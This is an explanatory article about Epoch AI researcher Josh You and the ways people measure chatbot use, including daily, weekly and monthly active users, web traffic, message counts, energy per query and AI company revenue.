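# Josh You and Epoch AI on how many people use AI chatbots

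## Who Josh You is and what he has published on chatbot use

Josh You is a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects and publishes data on artificial intelligence. Some of his work concerns how many people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Nobody counts all of these users directly. The companies release user numbers in earnings calls and press releases, but not all in the same unit. Analytics firms estimate traffic to the chatbots' websites, and pollsters survey samples of the public. Epoch says on its page *AI adoption and use* that AI tools reach hundreds of millions of people, and that there is little reliable data on who uses them and how.

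Jaime Sevilla and six colleagues launched Epoch in 2022 to study trends in machine learning and to forecast AI systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. By 2025 it was publishing more than a hundred pieces of work a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). Josh You collects and analyzes data on AI systems there, according to Epoch AI's *Josh You* page. He publishes mostly in two Epoch AI formats. *Data Insights* are short analyses, each built around one chart. *Gradient Updates* is a newsletter whose pieces give their authors' views, not necessarily the institute's.

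### What he has written that bears on use

The earliest relevant piece is a newsletter issue of 7 February 2025, *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). You estimated that a typical query took about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, a tenth of the figure then in circulation. Alex Erben and Ege Erdil gave substantial help with the research and calculations, and the text uses "we" for their joint judgment, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits the estimate to "Josh". To get from one query to ChatGPT's total electricity consumption, You needed the number of users and the number of messages. He took both from a published article, which gave 300 million users sending a billion messages a day.

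"Data on AI Companies" followed in September 2025. Josh You helped collect the data with John Croxton, Venkat Somala, Yafah Edelman and others, and he and Somala wrote the documentation. The dataset covers revenue, funding, staff and computing power. It also records the user, message and token counts that companies have published, which makes it his most direct contribution to work on chatbot use.

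On 27 August 2026, Josh You and Lynette Bye published "An update on AI's most important number", a newsletter piece on how quickly Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue is growing. Revenue is an indirect guide to how many people use a chatbot, because most users pay nothing. In April 2025, about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid subscription.

Most of his other work concerns chips and computing power. Of the ten latest items on his Epoch page in November 2026, only the revenue piece is on another subject. The others cover topics such as Google's custom chips, the companies that own the world's AI hardware, and how a war in Iran might affect data center construction. The users in "AI Chip Users", which Josh You introduced on 9 September 2026, are five leading AI laboratories, not members of the public. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines the quantity measured as the computing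 power that developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). The unit is the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

### Who wrote the adoption work

Readers who look up Epoch's work on chatbot adoption will mostly find writers other than Josh You. Arden Berg and Anson Ho wrote *After the ChatGPT Moment* (July 2025), which compares the spread of ChatGPT with that of electricity, telephones and other technologies. In December 2025, Epoch published a newsletter piece on the adoption of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* draws on a poll that Epoch ran with the firm Blue Rose Research.

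Epoch conducts the 2026 surveys with the polling company Ipsos. They are mainly the work of Caroline Falkman Olsson, a polling specialist at Epoch; Yafah Edelman, Epoch's chief strategy officer; and Amreeta Das, who joins the bylines from August. The same three made the ChatGPT usage explorer, a collection of real message histories.

| Date (2026) | Subject | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | AI use at work | Falkman Olsson, Edelman |
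| 15 April | Growth in use of Anthropic's Claude | Edelman, Falkman Olsson, Jaeho Lee |
| 22 April | Household income of each chatbot's users | Falkman Olsson, Lee |
| 6 August | Workers who hand tasks to AI instead of people | Falkman Olsson, Edelman, Das |
| 14 August | Free and employer-provided plans at work | Das, Falkman Olsson |
| 14 September | Near-daily use among US adults | Das, Falkman Olsson, Edelman |
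| 1 October | ChatGPT usage explorer | Das, Edelman, Falkman Olsson |

Others besides You have also written about revenue. In a February 2026 data insight, Luke Emberson and Edelman projected that Anthropic could pass OpenAI in annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) by the middle of that year.

### Daily, weekly and monthly users

The most common published figure is the number of active users, meaning the distinct users a company counts at least once in a day, a week or a month. The figure varies greatly with the period chosen.

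An active user is anyone who uses a chatbot at least once in a given period, whether or not they use it regularly. Suppose that in a four-week month, one person opens a chatbot every day, three open it once a week, and six open it only once. All ten are monthly users. Each week's count includes the daily user, the three weekly users and any of the other six who opened it that week, so it can be higher than four. Each day's count can likewise be higher than one, because it includes anyone else who opened the chatbot that day.

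| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 1 + 3 + 6 | 10 |
| Weekly active users, average week | 1 + 3 + 6/4 | 5.5 |
| Daily active users, average day | 1 + 3/7 + 6/28 | about 1.6 |

All three results describe the same ten people in the same month, but they respond to different changes in use. If the three weekly people start using the chatbot every day, the daily average rises from 1.6 to 4.2, while the weekly and monthly counts stay the same because they already included those people. If instead ten newcomers each try the chatbot once and never return, monthly users double to twenty, but the daily average rises only to about two.

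That kind of curiosity, or accidental use, may explain some very large monthly totals. Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram and has reported a billion monthly users for it. Epoch AI could not tell how many of them chose to use it and how many triggered it once by mistake.

It is easy to confuse weekly and monthly user counts. In May 2026 Google's Gemini app passed 900 million monthly users, and PPC Land's *Gemini hits 900 million users closing gap with ChatGPT fast* called this "level" with ChatGPT's figure from that February, which was weekly. A product with 900 million weekly users has at least that many monthly users and almost certainly more (nearly twice as many in the invented case), so the two were not level, though nobody can calculate the gap from these two numbers.

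Berg and Ho's estimates for ChatGPT show that the period matters even within a single product. They estimated that 30% of the US population was using ChatGPT weekly about two and a half years after its release, but that 7.4% was using it daily in March 2025, a month or two earlier. To get the daily figure, they multiplied a worldwide count of 160 million daily users by 15.7%, the US share of visits to ChatGPT's website, and divided by 340 million Americans. Using visits to estimate the number of people assumes that American users visit the site about as often as other users do. If they visit more often, 7.4% is too high. Epoch AI noted this assumption, which probably does little harm in a comparison with electricity and telephones.

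### Visits, messages and tokens

A visit is a session on a website, and analytics firms estimate how many there are. One person can make many visits. If the daily user in the example opens the chatbot twice a day and everyone else opens it once on each day they use it, the month has 74 visits, 56 of them by that one user. A rise in visits may therefore mean that more people are using the chatbot or that the same people are using it more often.

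Similarweb supplies much of the web traffic data on chatbot use, and the results depend on what analysts choose to measure. *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*, from Search Engine Journal, explains that Similarweb's own tracker measures total visits to each web domain, so a chatbot's "share" is its share of visits. The OECD.AI team also uses web traffic data in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, but they count unique, deduplicated visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sites, which is much closer to counting people. Both measures miss people who have switched from the website to the phone app, even if they use the chatbot as much as before.

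Intensity of use is how much each user does, measured in messages, minutes or tokens. If the daily user sends five messages a visit and the others send two, the group sends 316 messages in the month, 280 of them from the daily user. The average is nearly 32 messages a person and the median is two. Both figures are correct, but a journalist could use them to support opposite stories. If the daily user sent twice as many messages, the total would rise by 89% with no change in any count of users. This example is extreme, but use is also concentrated in the histories behind the ChatGPT usage explorer, where the top 10% of users sent 63% of all prompts.

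Message data is also incomplete. OpenAI's published analysis of a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 covers only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage for themselves. It leaves out messages people send through accounts their employers provide.

Token totals are an even less direct measure of how many people use chatbots. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes; for OpenAI's models, one token averages about three quarters of a word. Token totals rise when people write more and when models do. Josh You saw this in his work on energy, when he put five questions from his own chat history to three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, produced 540 tokens on average, while o1 and o3-mini, two "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, each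 averaged nearly 1,400. He called this a rough sanity check and warned against treating the averages as representative. Even so, each model got the same questions, so the roughly two-and-a-half-fold increase in tokens came from the choice of model.

### What a survey share measures

A survey result is a share of some population, so it includes people who use no chatbot, whom company counts leave out. If the ten people live in a village of twenty adults where nobody else has ever used a chatbot, a pollster who asks everybody about the past week will find five or six users, or about 27% of the village. If the pollster asks only "AI users", the share will be far higher, which is why the base of a percentage needs checking first. In Epoch's poll of late 2025, 3,382 of the 5,660 respondents had used an AI service in the past week, and only they answered some of the later questions.

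Surveys also avoid counting people twice when they use more than one chatbot. If four of the ten villagers also use a second company's chatbot, the two companies will report ten and four monthly users, which adds up to fourteen users in a group of ten people. A survey counts each respondent once, even if they name both services. But it relies on people remembering what they did last week and knowing that what they used was AI.

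Whether a survey percentage holds for a whole country depends on how the pollster recruited the respondents. Pollsters recruit a probability-based panel by random sampling, so its results can represent the population within a stated margin of error. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteer for online surveys. They may well be more likely than other people to use a chatbot, and weighting their answers by age or income will only partly correct for that.

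Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) calculates its 90% confidence intervals as p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. For the 35% of 5,660 respondents who had used ChatGPT in the past week, the margin is about one percentage point either way. This interval covers only random sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the panel had left out people who dislike computers. Blue Rose Research weighted this online sample to represent registered voters, so the 35% strictly applies to them, not to all adults.

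The ChatGPT usage explorer has a different selection problem. Its records run from December 2022 to December 2025 and come from 5,000 American members of the polling firm YouGov's panel, all of whom used ChatGPT in 2026 and agreed to share their histories. People who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and never went back are missing. The median of 14 messages a month for 2023 therefore covers only early users who were still using it three years later, and they were probably keener than most from the start.

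## How Epoch's dataset records company user counts

Josh You and his colleagues built "Data on AI Companies" from public statements by the companies and their executives, and from reports in established news outlets, which usually got the information from insiders or leaked documents. Epoch AI relies on public reports instead of proprietary databases so that anyone can use the figures for free and see where each one came from. The dataset records chatbot use in a table of entries called usage reports.

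### Which companies and products it covers

At its launch in September 2025, the dataset had seven companies, all developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) sets no formal criteria for inclusion. Epoch AI favored companies with models near the frontier and companies of great commercial importance. It put Perplexity, an AI search service, in a different category because Perplexity uses other companies' models. It classed Microsoft as a cloud company, although Microsoft has its own chatbot, Copilot. Epoch AI also left out Alibaba for lack of data. Adding up the dataset's user counts would therefore miss many chatbot users, and it would also count some people twice.

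Each usage report names the product it covers and, where it matters, the subscription tier. For its main chart, Epoch AI uses each company's flagship product, such as a general-purpose chatbot, and leaves out narrower ones such as AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. The choice makes a big difference for Google. In July 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). He gave a separate figure of more than a billion for AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Adding the two figures would presumably count many people twice.

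### From a published claim to a usage report

Josh You and colleagues illustrate the table with an entry called "ChatGPT 50M WAU" (WAU stands for weekly active users).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and product | OpenAI, ChatGPT |
| Active users | 50,000,000 |
| Period | Weekly |
| Daily messages and daily tokens | Empty |
| Date the figure refers to | 25 March 2023 |
| Date of publication | 14 September 2025 |
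| Source type | Company disclosure |
| Confidence | Likely |

The figure comes from a chart in *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's research paper on its users. Epoch's collectors read it off with a plot digitizer, a program that converts points on an image of a chart into numbers, and rounded the result to the nearest 5 million. Rounding alone means the reading could have been anywhere from 47.5 to 52.5 million, and reading the chart adds some error too. According to a note in the entry, the line covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the paper, likewise says it leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

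The two dates in this entry are almost two and a half years apart. Plotting the figure by its publication date would show ChatGPT with 50 million weekly users in September 2025, when it had more than 700 million. Smaller dating errors matter too. Epoch's December 2025 newsletter piece on adoption gives ChatGPT nearly 800 million weekly users by August 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) has it passing 700 million by the same month. The newsletter piece also puts growth in that period at roughly 50 million users a month, so a difference of nearly 100 million amounts to about two months of growth.

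Epoch's dataset classifies the source of each user count as a company disclosure, a media report or "other". Company disclosures are official statements, even when a newspaper reports them, as in a story quoting a chief executive's speech. Media reports are exclusives, where only the press has the information. "Other" includes credible outside estimates.

The confidence rating depends on how credible the source is and how specific the figure is:

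- **Confident:** a primary or official source gives a specific figure.
- **Likely:** the source is reliable but secondary, such as a credible news report.
- **Uncertain:** the source is less credible, or the claim itself is very uncertain.

Epoch AI rates the 50 million figure only "likely" even though it has an official source, presumably because someone had to read it off a chart. Epoch AI mentions only the ratings "confident" and "likely" on the dataset's main page.

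The table held 33 usage reports at launch. Of these, 24 gave active users, 9 gave daily messages and 4 gave daily tokens, with some reports giving more than one kind of figure. Seventeen had a second source. Epoch kept three off its main chart, as it usually does when a figure is not comparable with the others. There are only 24 user counts for seven companies, and the gaps between them can be long. These totals are as of 30 September 2025. Epoch updates the downloadable file daily, so the table has probably grown since.

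### Why user counts do not convert

Message and token counts can be converted between time periods. Each message is sent on a single day, so dividing a week's total by seven gives a daily average. According to *ChatGPT and Claude Usage Studies Reveal Shifting AI Adoption Patterns*, OpenAI's paper reported 18 billion messages a week, which is about 2.6 billion a day. The dataset can therefore store every message count as a daily figure.

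Daily user counts can't be added up to get a weekly count, because the same people come back. Someone who used a chatbot every day would be counted seven times. Josh You and colleagues therefore keep the period each company used for its count, and they rule out calculating daily users from monthly users or the reverse.

It is possible to work out a range, though. In a four-week month, every monthly user turns up in at least one week and at most four. If M is the number of monthly users and W is the average number of weekly users, then:

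M/4 ≤ W ≤ M

Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, PPC Land reported. That puts its weekly users between 250 million and 1 billion. OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT is 1.2 billion weekly users, which is between 1.2 and 4.8 times Gemini's.

Narrowing the range requires a ratio from another source, and that ratio seems to vary widely between products. For ChatGPT, the research firm Kepios estimated from August 2025 web traffic that there were about 1.3 monthly users for every weekly user, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. At that ratio, the average monthly user would use ChatGPT in about three weeks out of four.

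The analyst Apoorv Agrawal put Gemini's weekly users at 200 to 250 million in February 2026, according to *ChatGPT Hits 800M Weekly Users as AI Apps Cross 1.2 Billion Total* (2026). Alphabet reported more than 750 million monthly users in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. These figures imply a ratio of monthly to weekly users of at least 3 to 1, close to the maximum of 4 to 1, which would mean that most Gemini users opened the app in only one week of the month. That may be true, but Agrawal and Alphabet may also have been counting different things.

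Kepios's weekly-to-monthly ratio for ChatGPT would convert Gemini's 1 billion monthly users to about 770 million weekly users, while the ratio from Agrawal's estimate would give about 270 to 330 million. The first result is more than twice the second, which is a good reason not to convert the published monthly figure.

### ChatGPT's weekly users since 2023

OpenAI has given weekly user figures for ChatGPT often enough to make a rough series. Simon Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records two of the figures below, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in a speech on 6 October 2025. Two more come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. The 2026 figures come from CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, a report by The Information, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

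| Date of figure | Weekly users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50 million (consumer plans) | You and colleagues |
| 2023, no month given | 100 million | Willison |
| January 2025 | Under 400 million | Epoch AI |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Digital Watch |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Digital Watch |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | Willison |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | CTV News |
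| Late July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | The Information |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

The last increase is surprisingly large. ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users in the five months to late July, then apparently another 200 million in two months. OpenAI's phrase "our collective 1.2B weekly users" could refer to users of ChatGPT alone or of all its products. A Serbian news report, *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026), attributes the whole number to ChatGPT.

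Including Codex users would not explain the jump. Codex had just over 2 million weekly users earlier in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI*, and even very fast growth would leave it far short of 200 million. Growth may have sped up, or the July report may have relied on outdated figures.

ChatGPT also reached "a billion users" more than once in 2026, depending on the measure. Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT phone app had a billion monthly users by about June, according to The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. That summer OpenAI announced that its models reached more than a billion "active users", but the statement CTV News quoted didn't give a period. In late July The Information reported that ChatGPT was only approaching a billion weekly users. Anyone adding OpenAI's summer announcement to Epoch's dataset would have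 to leave the period blank or guess it.

### Claude, which has no regular count

Anthropic does not regularly publish a user count for Claude. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the figures in the news were about spending. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). The number of customers is a poor guide to the number of people using Claude, because one such customer may be a company with thousands of employees using it or a software firm that builds it into its own product.

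Outsiders have to estimate the rest. Mehta's TechCrunch article *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Sensor Tower put Claude at about 245 million monthly users worldwide in mid-2026. The number appears to be Sensor Tower's "True Audience" measure, which the firm's *State of Web 2026* (2026) defines as a brand's app users, mobile web visitors and desktop web visitors, with duplicates removed.

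Most of Claude's users seem to be on the web. Mentat's *Winning the bill, losing the phone* cites a Sensor Tower estimate of about 56 million monthly users for the mobile app in mid-2026. If both figures describe the same month, about 189 million people used only the website. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) also attributes Claude's growth mainly to its web presence.

Leaving out web users makes Claude look much smaller relative to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's app has about 18 times as many monthly users as Claude's. On True Audience, ChatGPT's share had fallen below 50% and Claude's had risen to 10.3%, a ratio of less than five to one.

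Sensor Tower's figure may overcount Claude's users, because a web visitor may open Claude's site and leave without typing anything. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a stricter test for its regional trends, counting users as active only if they sent a message in the past seven days. Sensor Tower's figure may also miss people who use Claude inside another company's software, since they may never open Anthropic's app or website. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so there could be many such people.

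A much lower estimate, about 19 million monthly web users in early 2025, also circulates. It is hard to trace to an original source, so it is impossible to check how it was calculated. The later figure of 245 million includes app users, so the web-only figure of 189 million is a fairer comparison. That would still be roughly a tenfold increase if both estimates are sound. Epoch's dataset could record numbers like these under its "other" source type, but the 19 million figure would probably be rated no higher than "uncertain".

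### How far to trust a single count

Epoch AI warns against treating individual data points as completely reliable. Companies sometimes make false claims despite legal incentives not to, and journalism is an imperfect check on them. Companies can also publish numbers that are accurate but misleading.

Multiple accounts are probably a minor problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its weekly count may be slightly too high because one person can have several accounts or devices, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. Limits on free use give people a reason to open a second account. If one user in twenty had a second active account, 1.2 billion accounts would belong to about 1.14 billion people. The growth trend would hardly change unless second accounts became much more common. Account sharing has the opposite effect, because several people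 are counted as one.

Bundling can distort a count far more. Meta reports a billion monthly users for its built-in assistant, Meta AI, but Sensor Tower gives it less than 5% of the assistant market. If Claude's 10.3% share corresponds to its 245 million users, 5% is about 120 million people. The figures probably differ because True Audience covers a brand's own app and website, so someone who asks Meta AI a question inside WhatsApp would not count. Epoch's ratings would not reflect this problem, because an official announcement with a specific number meets the definition of "confident" even if many of the people counted opened the assistant by accident.

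Companies also choose which figures to publish. In *AI metrics*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls weekly active users "a pretty weak metric", since a tool that someone opens once a week is not changing their life. He still prefers it to asking people whether they have used AI in the past year, because it is at least specific. A weekly count is also stricter than the monthly count that Google and Meta publish, and OpenAI could report a larger number by switching to monthly users. But when OpenAI compared ChatGPT with its rivals in 2026, it used web visits, app sessions and time spent, all of which favor a product with frequent users.

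Companies' choices about when to publish also affect the record. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and The Information reported in July that ChatGPT was nearing a billion, seven months later than the company had planned. A dataset built only from company announcements would have left out that delay. Outside estimates help check the rough size of the numbers. Sensor Tower's estimate of a billion monthly app users in mid-2026 fits reasonably well with the weekly figures of 900 million from OpenAI in February and nearly a billion from The Information in July.

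## What traffic, messages and revenue add to user counts

Companies decide when to publish user counts, but analytics firms can estimate a website's traffic every month without the owner's help. Message totals and revenue show how much people use a chatbot and how much they pay for it, which user counts don't measure.

### How Similarweb estimates visits

Similarweb combines four kinds of data. Some websites share their own analytics with the firm. It also runs consumer products that record anonymous activity on people's devices, gets data from partners such as internet providers, and collects public information from the web. Similarweb says statistical models then turn these data into an estimate for each site.

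In Similarweb's *Total Visits*, a visit begins when someone opens a page and ends after 30 minutes without activity, or at midnight. Someone who asks ChatGPT twenty questions in a row makes one visit, while someone who asks three questions an hour apart makes three. Visit counts are therefore a poor guide to how heavily people use a chatbot, even on its website.

The measure in Similarweb's *Unique Visitors* is closer to a count of people, but it counts devices. It adds desktop and mobile web visitors without removing the overlap, so a person who opens Claude in both a laptop browser and a phone browser counts twice. Similarweb's *Understand Absolute Reach with Deduplicated Traffic Data* introduced a separate measure that removes this overlap.

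Similarweb's traffic estimates can be useful for trends even when the totals are well off. *Measuring user interactions with websites* compared Similarweb with Google Analytics, which measures traffic directly, on 86 websites over 12 months. Similarweb's figures were about 20% lower for visits and 40% lower for unique visitors, but the two services ranked the sites similarly. If Similarweb misses a fifth of visits every year, its growth rates will still be right. Similarweb expects its estimates to match the trend in a site's own data, but not the exact numbers.

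### Why ChatGPT's web traffic grew more slowly than its users

Epoch AI reported in its December 2025 newsletter piece that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025. Weekly users grew about threefold over a similar period, so visits per weekly user fell by about half. Epoch AI suggested that people might have moved to the phone app, which Similarweb's website figures don't include.

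If each user still opened ChatGPT as often as before, this explanation requires the website's share of all sessions to have halved, for example from 80% to 40%. Such a large shift is possible, since people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025, more than any other app. However, someone who installed it on two phones may be counted twice.

Another possibility is that newcomers used ChatGPT less often than earlier users. Messages per user rose during most of that year, which counts against this, but newcomers could have made fewer, longer visits. Errors in Similarweb's estimates are a less likely cause, because they would have had to change a lot within a year.

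The gap is smaller in the most recent months Epoch AI looked at. ChatGPT's web traffic was essentially flat from September 2025, but its monthly users also grew by only 5% between August and November. Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% in the same three months. Its web traffic also rose, but from a smaller base and not by enough to raise the two chatbots' combined traffic.

In November 2025, ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in its app, only about 6% more than in March. Gemini's users spent about 11 minutes, up roughly 120%. Epoch AI concluded that individuals were probably using chatbots much more intensely than before, but acknowledged that the evidence was limited. The app figures support this conclusion much better for Gemini than for ChatGPT.

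### The OECD's estimates by country

The OECD.AI team used Similarweb's data to estimate the share of the population using chatbots in 37 countries that belong to the Global Partnership on AI. On average, the share rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*. Singapore had the highest rate and the largest increase, from 36% to 63%. Use more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye.

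The team counted people who visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, without double-counting those who visited more than one, and divided the total by the country's population. It left out other chatbots because almost everyone who uses them also visits one of these three. Someone who visits one chatbot on two devices would still be counted twice, unless the team also used Similarweb's cross-device measure.

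Leaving out app users biases the estimates in the other direction. If people are moving from websites to apps, as Epoch AI suggested, the true increase could be larger than ten percentage points. The estimates also omit people who use AI inside other software.

The OECD.AI team found that 27% of the population used a chatbot in an average month of the last quarter of 2025, and it checked its results against two other sources. Eurostat's survey found that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated 30% across the partnership countries it covered. Both figures are raised by longer measurement periods, three months for Eurostat and six for Microsoft. Eurostat's respondents may also have counted the AI summaries in Google's search results.

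The correlation across countries was 0.63 with Eurostat and 0.78 with Microsoft. The sources tend to rank countries in a similar order, but all three could still be too high or too low.

The team also found that the average visit had grown from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 minutes in early 2026, and took this as a sign of more intensive use. Similarweb's *Average Visit Duration* defines a visit's length as the time between a person's first and last actions on the site. If someone asks one question, reads the answer for ten minutes and closes the page, this may therefore be recorded as a very short visit. Slower answers could also lengthen visits if people wait for each answer before typing their next question.

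### What messages per user can show

OpenAI has published message totals alongside user counts at least twice. In December 2024 it announced 300 million weekly users and a billion user messages a day, according to PYMNTS (2024). In August 2025 it was about to reach 700 million weekly users and had passed three billion messages a day, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*.

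| | December 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Weekly users | 300 million | 700 million |
| Messages a day per weekly user | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The average number of daily messages per weekly ChatGPT user rose by about 29% in eight months, even though the user base more than doubled and newcomers might be expected to use a chatbot less. ChatGPT gained 400 million weekly users and two billion daily messages, or five daily messages for each additional user. The newcomers sent more messages than the earlier users had, the earlier users sent more than before, or both.

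The ratio cannot show which. It also can't be used to describe a typical user, since a small group of very heavy users could account for most of the increase. The figure of 4.3 messages a day is an average over every day of the week, including days when a weekly user never opened ChatGPT, so people sent more on the days they used it.

The result also depends heavily on the message count used. Besides the three billion messages, Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users—and OpenAI Hits $12B in Revenue* gives about 2.5 billion daily prompts. Dividing that by 700 million gives 3.6 daily prompts per weekly user, an increase of only 7% since December. The 2.5 billion figure is close to the 2.6 billion a day that OpenAI's researchers found for consumer plans in June 2025. The 700 million users included people on business and education plans, so dividing a consumer message total by that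 number makes the average too low.

The rise in messages was clearer over a full year. Daily messages on consumer plans grew nearly sixfold, from about 451 million in June 2024 to over 2.6 billion in June 2025, according to TechSpot. Weekly users roughly quadrupled in the year to August 2025. TechSpot also reported that long-standing users often sent a steady number of messages for long periods and increased their use only after OpenAI released a new feature or upgrade.

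Following the same people over time is a better way to see whether use deepens. OpenAI did this with a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, comparing each user's latest 28 days with their first 28. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day. Only accounts opened by about the end of November were six months old when the data ended, so the 50% figure covers a fairly narrow group of newcomers. The sample also left out business accounts, people under 18, and anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days.

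### How assumptions about use affect You's energy estimate

Estimates of ChatGPT's energy use can depend heavily on the length of a typical exchange. In an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Josh You estimated that a typical GPT-4o query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, compared with 3 watt-hours in a widely repeated estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries.

You started with an answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words. Generating one token takes about two calculations for each active parameter, meaning each of the model's internal numbers that it uses for that token. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4o, so he assumed 100 billion active parameters:

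500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion calculations

An Nvidia H100 chip can do nearly 1,000 trillion calculations a second at its peak, so the answer would take about a tenth of a second. Josh You assumed that chips answering queries reach only 10% of their peak speed, which makes it one second. Each chip can draw up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the power for the server and data center, and he assumed it draws 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts comes to about 0.3 watt-hours.

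The older estimate assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Josh You considered output length the most important reason for the difference from his own estimate, ahead of newer chips and a smaller model. With 2,000 output tokens, his calculation gives 1.2 watt-hours, even though it assumes a newer chip and a smaller model.

His figure of 500 tokens was also deliberately high. A study of chatbot conversations by Chiang and colleagues had found that answers averaged roughly half that length, which would lower the estimate to about 0.15 watt-hours.

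Long inputs matter even more. Josh You estimated 2.5 watt-hours for a query with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a short academic paper, and almost 40 watt-hours for 100,000 tokens. If just one query in a hundred had an input of 100,000 tokens and the rest were typical, the average would be about 0.7 watt-hours, more than twice his estimate for a typical query. So the average depends on how often people upload long documents, which neither user counts nor message counts measure.

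Josh You estimated ChatGPT's average power demand from its daily messages, without using the number of weekly users. He multiplied 0.3 watt-hours per message by a billion messages a day, which gives 12.5 megawatts for all of ChatGPT. At three billion messages a day, it would be 37.5 megawatts, assuming the typical query stayed the same.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives Epoch's newer estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. This is twice Josh You's earlier estimate, but queries have not necessarily become twice as energy-intensive, because the newer figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model and his does not. You estimated that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. Spread over nine months of ChatGPT use at a billion messages a day, that adds nearly 0.2 watt-hours to each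 query, before counting any experiments or failed training runs.

Ostrovsky reports that more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, so the 0.6 figure is relevant to most people. That figure would be far too low for AI agents such as Claude Code, which take in more text, work on it for longer and write more. A small number of people using agents could therefore raise total energy use considerably while barely changing the user count.

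### What revenue growth measures

Revenue combines the number of paying customers with how much each spends. Epoch AI's December 2025 piece treated it as a measure of total use, covering both how widely chatbots had spread and how intensively people used them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) examined how fast revenue was growing. It added together the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with and overtaking OpenAI.

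| Period | Combined annualized revenue | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7× |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5× |

The last rate is extrapolated from revenue growth of 3.5 times by August, which would become about 7.5 times over a full year at the same pace. You and Bye noted that growth might already be slowing. The two companies nearly doubled their combined revenue in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double it again. The reported dates and amounts are too uncertain for this difference to be strong evidence of a slowdown.

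The two companies also account for sales differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only the part it receives, while Anthropic records the full price. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose from about 30% at the start of the year to over 60% in August, so this difference probably makes the combined growth look somewhat faster than it was.

Revenue is a weak guide to the number of chatbot users, mainly because few users pay. ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025, about 5% of its weekly users. Epoch AI calculates that at $20 a month, they would bring in $8.4 billion a year, at least 70% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time. If the other 95% doubled their use or stopped using ChatGPT, there would be little immediate effect on subscription revenue.

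Revenue has since grown much faster than the number of users. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled between August 2025 and August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. ChatGPT's weekly users grew around 40% in about the same period, from 700 million to nearly a billion. OpenAI's revenue per weekly user about doubled, though some of that money came from businesses and developers who may not use ChatGPT.

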